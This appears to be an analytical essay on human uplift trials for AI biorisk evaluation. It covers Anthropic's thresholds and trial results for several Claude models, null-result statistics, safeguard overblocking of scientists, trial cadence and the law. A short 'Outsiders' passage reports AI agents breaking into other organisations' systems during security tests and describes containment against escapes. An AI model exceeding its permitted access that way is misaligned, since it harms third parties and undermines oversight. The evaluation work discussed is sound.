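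Paying participants less can make a study's results less reliable. METR spent roughly $74,000 on pay in its first trial with programmers. It cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour for the second trial, which saved about $160,000 if the 800 or so tasks took two hours each. But METR partly blames the lower pay for that trial's unreliable results. As more people depend on AI at work, researchers may have to pay them more to do tasks without it.

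Nobody seems to have published the total cost of a field pilot like Penda's. The work included rewriting software, coaching clinicians and having doctors assess 5,666 visits. If one doctor spent ten minutes on each record, the assessments alone would have taken more than 900 hours. Consultations with the AI assistant also ran longer. Over roughly 20,000 visits, they took up more than 1,100 extra hours of clinicians' and patients' time, which may not appear in any research budget.

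### Costs that fall on other people

Zhang and colleagues asked participants for up to 13 hours on their longest tasks, while Active Site asked for 156. Payment can compensate people for their time, but it doesn't undo harm. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving 1,000 people a warmer model instead of a colder one would leave about 43 more of them with a possible early sign of dependence.

According to Righetti, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a long trial would delay any benefits to people waiting for the model. Suppose clinics with 30,000 visits a month have an assistant that prevents treatment errors in 7% of visits, and a new model would raise that to 8%. A three-month delay would mean about 900 visits with an error that the new model would have prevented. If the clinics had no assistant, the figure would be 7,200. Delay therefore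 does much less harm when people already have a model that is nearly as good. It may prevent more harm than it causes if the trial finds a serious problem, but nobody can know beforehand whether it will.

**Outsiders.** A realistic test can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Evaluators can reduce the risk by cutting agents off from the internet, building imitations of the online services the agents need and having staff watch for escapes. These precautions make a test more expensive, and an imitation may leave out the details that make a real system hard to attack.

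## How do the results enter a release decision?

Developers rarely wait for an uplift trial before releasing a model. They decide in advance which abilities would call for stronger safeguards, run several tests for those abilities, and add the safeguards if they can't show that the model lacks those abilities. Anthropic has published the most about how trials with people inform these decisions. Its trials have usually had about ten people per group, and it has weighed the results together with benchmark scores and experts' opinions.

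### From a capability threshold to safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. Nobody can test this directly, so Anthropic runs safer tests and sets a cutoff for most of them.

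In 2025, Anthropic relied mainly on tests that could rule out an ability. Tests that could confirm one were harder to run and typically needed a trial with people. Anthropic says its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement after considering all the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may separate testers from decision-makers in this way to protect the testers from pressure to launch.

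Developers also leave a margin for error by setting test thresholds below the level that would worry them. Google DeepMind, for example, uses "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it reaches the capability threshold.

If a developer can't rule out the ability, it chooses safeguards. In biology, these are mainly classifiers that block dangerous requests. Developers may also protect the model better against theft and exempt vetted users from some of the blocks.

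### Claude Opus 4 and a result below the line

For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. This was one of several tests that bore on the decision:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
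| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control score; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times (63% against 25%) |
| Two long virology tasks for agents | Below 50% rules out the ability; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above the line, as its predecessor had been |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
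| Expert red teaming | None | More risk in some steps, but critical errors remained |

The trial result of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, and every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic nevertheless considered the result too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold. It released the model with a stronger set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, and describes the decision as precautionary.

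The small group sizes support this caution. Anthropic reported the scores as 63% ± 13% and 25% ± 13%. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.8, so the true uplift could easily have been above the 2.8 threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model in the same trial, scored 42% ± 11%, which gives a ratio of 1.70 and an interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.6, entirely below the threshold. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with lighter safeguards. However, participants used an earlier, probably less capable version of the model, so the interval may be too low.

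The upper threshold, a ratio of 5, was less well chosen because no model could have reached it in this trial. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. When a threshold depends on the control group's score, researchers need to check it once they know that score.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asks whether Anthropic's tests supported the decision. The tests didn't show that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, because the threshold concerns making and using a weapon and the trial measured written plans. But Anthropic claimed only that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and the results support that weaker claim.

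### Trials with biologists

In later trials, Anthropic tested whether a model could help people who already had expertise. Participants with PhD-level training in biology wrote a laboratory protocol for producing a virus that is difficult to make. Graders scored each protocol for quality and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the procedure.

| Model | With the model | Internet only | Average score, with and without | Critical failures with the model | Anthropic's line |
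| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 10 people | 11 people | 67% and about 34% | 5.8 | Over 2 times the control score, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 12 people | 6 people | About 64% and 37% | 4.3 | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures |

Opus 4.5 raised scores by a factor of 1.97, just short of Anthropic's pre-registered threshold of 2. If one person in the control group had scored about six points lower, the model would have crossed it. Anthropic had described the threshold as an important signal, not an automatic trigger, and it kept the existing safeguards partly because other tests also fell short. That decision seems defensible, but the trial was too small to distinguish 1.97 from 2, or probably from 2.5.

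Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have crossed the line of 4.5 that Anthropic had used for Opus 4.5. But by then Anthropic had lowered the line to 1.8 and moved the trial from its evidence about the higher threshold to its evidence about known weapons. A good argument for the lower line is that a protocol with four critical failures still wouldn't work, and Anthropic had warned in the Opus 4.5 system card that it might revise the line. But outsiders will find it easier to trust a changed line if the developer publishes the change and the reason for it before running the next trial.

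The change probably made little difference to the safeguards. Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos Preview had reached the threshold for known weapons, but applied classifiers and access controls as if it had. It concluded that the model had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19. Its policy on catastrophic risks didn't require it to limit the model to selected partners.

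For the higher threshold, Anthropic gave ten biologists the model and up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They sometimes saw the model elaborate on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. All ten participants had the model, so the trial relied on graders' opinions and comparisons with earlier models to judge uplift.

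Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which indicates that the model saved them meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and none gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. If a third of the experts had given it a 4, Anthropic would have taken that as a meaningful sign that the model might have reached the higher threshold.

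These decisions therefore depend more and more on judgement. Anthropic acknowledges in the Mythos Preview card that it relied more on judgement because many of the objectively scored tests had become too easy for the model. MCNAIR's independent review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 likewise found that most of the case against the higher threshold rested on weaknesses seen in red teaming. Expert opinion may well be the best evidence available for such unusual work, but it's hard for outsiders to check, and a different dozen experts might give different ratings.

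Anthropic has since revised the higher threshold (*Risk Report*, 2026). In September, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not for new ones. It found that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses, and it kept the biological safeguards it had already applied to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

### What other developers publish

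OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a web browser and other tools. It treated the agent as "High" in biology and switched on the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers from the same month, lists an uplift trial only for Anthropic. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI all read "None". This suggests that trials were not a routine part of these six developers' releases, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial in 2024.

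Google DeepMind publishes separate reports on severe risks for some of its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and compares test results with its alert thresholds. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 mentions testing for biological misuse but gives no figures. The missing figures matter more than they would for most developers, because Meta let people download the model and can't add safeguards to the copies they already have.

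### When can a null result justify lighter safeguards?

A null result should reduce concern only as much as the trial's statistical power allows. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model doubles novices' odds of success at a dangerous task. It runs a trial with a 36% chance of detecting such an effect, about the same as Active Site's laboratory trial had, and finds nothing. If the trial has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance that the model doubles the odds is now:

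(0.30 × 0.64) / (0.30 × 0.64 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

The developer should be only slightly less worried than before. With 90% power, the same null result would have reduced the chance to about 4%.

A developer that compares a trial's confidence interval with the largest uplift it would accept must also measure both the same way. In Active Site's pooled analysis of all its tasks, the upper end of the interval for a typical task was 2.62, below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable for written plans. But Anthropic compared average scores, while Active Site estimated people's chances of succeeding at a laboratory task. If 20% of people could do a task without AI, a ratio of 2.62 would mean about 52% could do it with AI, which a developer might reasonably find unacceptable.

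The Frontier Model Forum adds that a slightly different scenario might reveal a danger that a trial missed. Trial participants also don't face some of a real attacker's obstacles, such as finding a laboratory. This makes success more likely with or without the model, so we can't infer from it whether a trial overestimates or underestimates uplift.

Lighter safeguards would be easier to defend if the trial had enough statistical power, participants used the model well, the task captured the main obstacle in the threat model, and the model being released were no more capable than the one in the trial. Active Site's result can't meet the last condition for a model released in late 2026, because participants used models from mid-2025.

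### Why do developers act before a trial is finished?

Developers act on benchmark scores largely because they have little else by release day. The Frontier Model Forum says that testing a model for the specific skills a misuse project would require takes a few days to a couple of weeks. Even Anthropic's small trials took too long to run on the final model. For Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran them on earlier versions without safeguards, then used automated tests to check that the released models had similar abilities.

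The possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Unnecessary safeguards inconvenience many people until the developer removes them, but nobody can undo an epidemic that someone started with help from a model without safeguards. A developer may therefore reasonably add safeguards even if it thinks the model is probably harmless.

The weakness of this approach is that it can justify adding safeguards but not removing them. Once models outscore experts on a benchmark, the benchmark can't rule out danger from those models or any later ones. The safeguards then stay in place by default unless the developer has different evidence, such as a good trial. Without trials, the precaution Anthropic called provisional could easily stay in place indefinitely.

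### The burden on scientists

Most people who ask detailed questions about viruses are students, doctors and researchers, so strict safeguards mainly affect legitimate users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent questions that triggered the model's biology safeguards to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published in the newsletter thezvi, described the range of affected questions as "sometimes comically" broad.

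Anthropic apparently agreed that it had blocked too much. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives. It continued to block work that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes in areas such as virology and toxicology. Biology blocks fell by roughly another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security, though Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5.

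Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as the earlier ones. If so, many of the earlier blocks did not protect anyone. Data on how often blocked requests came from people with harmful aims would help, but developers can rarely find this out.

Anthropic justifies keeping the less restricted Mythos 5.2 for verified organisations by arguing that strong safeguards on Fable allow it to offer that version to everyone (quoted in NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two versions are better for scientists than one heavily restricted model. But a large institute will probably find it easier to prove its identity than a student or a small laboratory in a country where Anthropic has few contacts.

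Credentials don't guarantee good intentions. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). This strengthens the case for monitoring verified users as well as checking who they are. The incident doesn't show how much Claude helped the scientists, which would take a comparison with what they could have done without it.

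In his METR post, Luca Righetti argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Classifiers for dangerous biology probably took months to develop, and using them early lets a developer find and fix false positives. Fable 5's history fits this argument, although the early blocks hindered some scientists' work.

### Could trials run twice a year?

Righetti thinks it isn't feasible to run a full randomized trial for every model. He proposes large trials about twice a year, separately from any release. Their results would show how far developers can trust the quicker benchmarks they use in between. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that developers could use large human studies to periodically assess the overall risk from AI and apply the results to representative models.

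Suppose a January trial finds that models scoring around 55% on a virology benchmark raise novices' success rate in the laboratory from 7% to 10%. A developer whose new model scores 57% in March can assume a similar effect and keep the same safeguards. In May, another model scores 75%. No trial has covered a model that strong, so the developer adds stricter safeguards until the next trial in July.

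This depends on benchmark scores tracking what people can do, and one trial can't show that they do. Two trials a year would give researchers only four points of comparison after two years, and by then models may score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to tell them apart. Researchers could learn more from each trial by testing a weaker and a stronger model in separate arms, though they would need more participants.

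Results would also have to arrive faster. Active Site's last session was in August 2025, and its paper appeared in February 2026. On that schedule, the next trial would begin before anyone had learned from the previous one. Righetti suggests that if developers ever need constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial that recruits new people as new models appear.

He limits his proposal to releases that developers can largely reverse. If a company runs a model on its own computers and a later trial shows more uplift than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards for everyone. Several months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The proposal doesn't work if people can download the model, if the harms are so severe that a few months of exposure would be unacceptable, or if the next trial is too far away.

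A company can only partly reverse the release of a model it controls, because tighter safeguards don't undo what users have already learned. A developer planning to publish a model's weights has a much stronger reason to wait for a trial, because it can't recall the weights after publishing them.

### What does the law require?

None of the three main sets of rules for the most capable models requires a study with human participants.

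The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models can sign its safety chapter, which commits them to testing for severe risks with state-of-the-art methods and reporting the results to the EU's AI Office. The code lists human uplift studies, benchmarks and red teaming as examples of suitable methods, but a developer can comply without running an uplift study.

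California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law covers risks such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but it leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

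New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Like the California law, it doesn't require them to test models with people.

Leaving the method open makes some sense, because a law that required a particular trial in 2026 might be out of date by 2028. But a developer that must summarise every assessment it has made has some reason to avoid a trial that might produce an awkward result. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring developers to explain why they chose not to run an uplift study when the relevant benchmarks had become too easy for the model.

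### What system cards leave out

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, which draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, argues that developers' reports often omit basic information about their tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence supports a claim about risk. It gives the example of Anthropic's planning trial for Claude 4, which it says could be very informative, but less so if others can't examine its methods.

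The standard is a checklist with a three-page template. A report should state the threat each test addresses and which results would rule the danger in or out. It should also give the number of test items, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the uncertainty in the scores and how the human comparison group was recruited. The checklist also covers the release decision, including how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them.

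Anthropic's reports on its trials meet some of these requirements: they state the thresholds, describe the tasks and disclose several weaknesses. But the text on the Opus 4.5 trial omits the number of participants, which Anthropic gave more than four months later in the Mythos Preview card. That card also reports an average of 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5, while the original card reports 5.8. The difference is small, but readers need to know whether Anthropic regraded the protocols or made a mistake.

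The main checklist covers benchmarks, and an appendix gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. A checklist for trials would need to cover recruitment, dropouts, whether control participants secretly used AI, and practice with the model beforehand. Many of these items could come from the earlier guidelines for randomized trials.

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details, since a full grading rubric for a virus protocol could help someone make the virus. The standard recommends giving such material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body in the report. Developers could still publish with every trial the number of people in each group, the spread of their scores and the hours they worked, since none of these details is dangerous.
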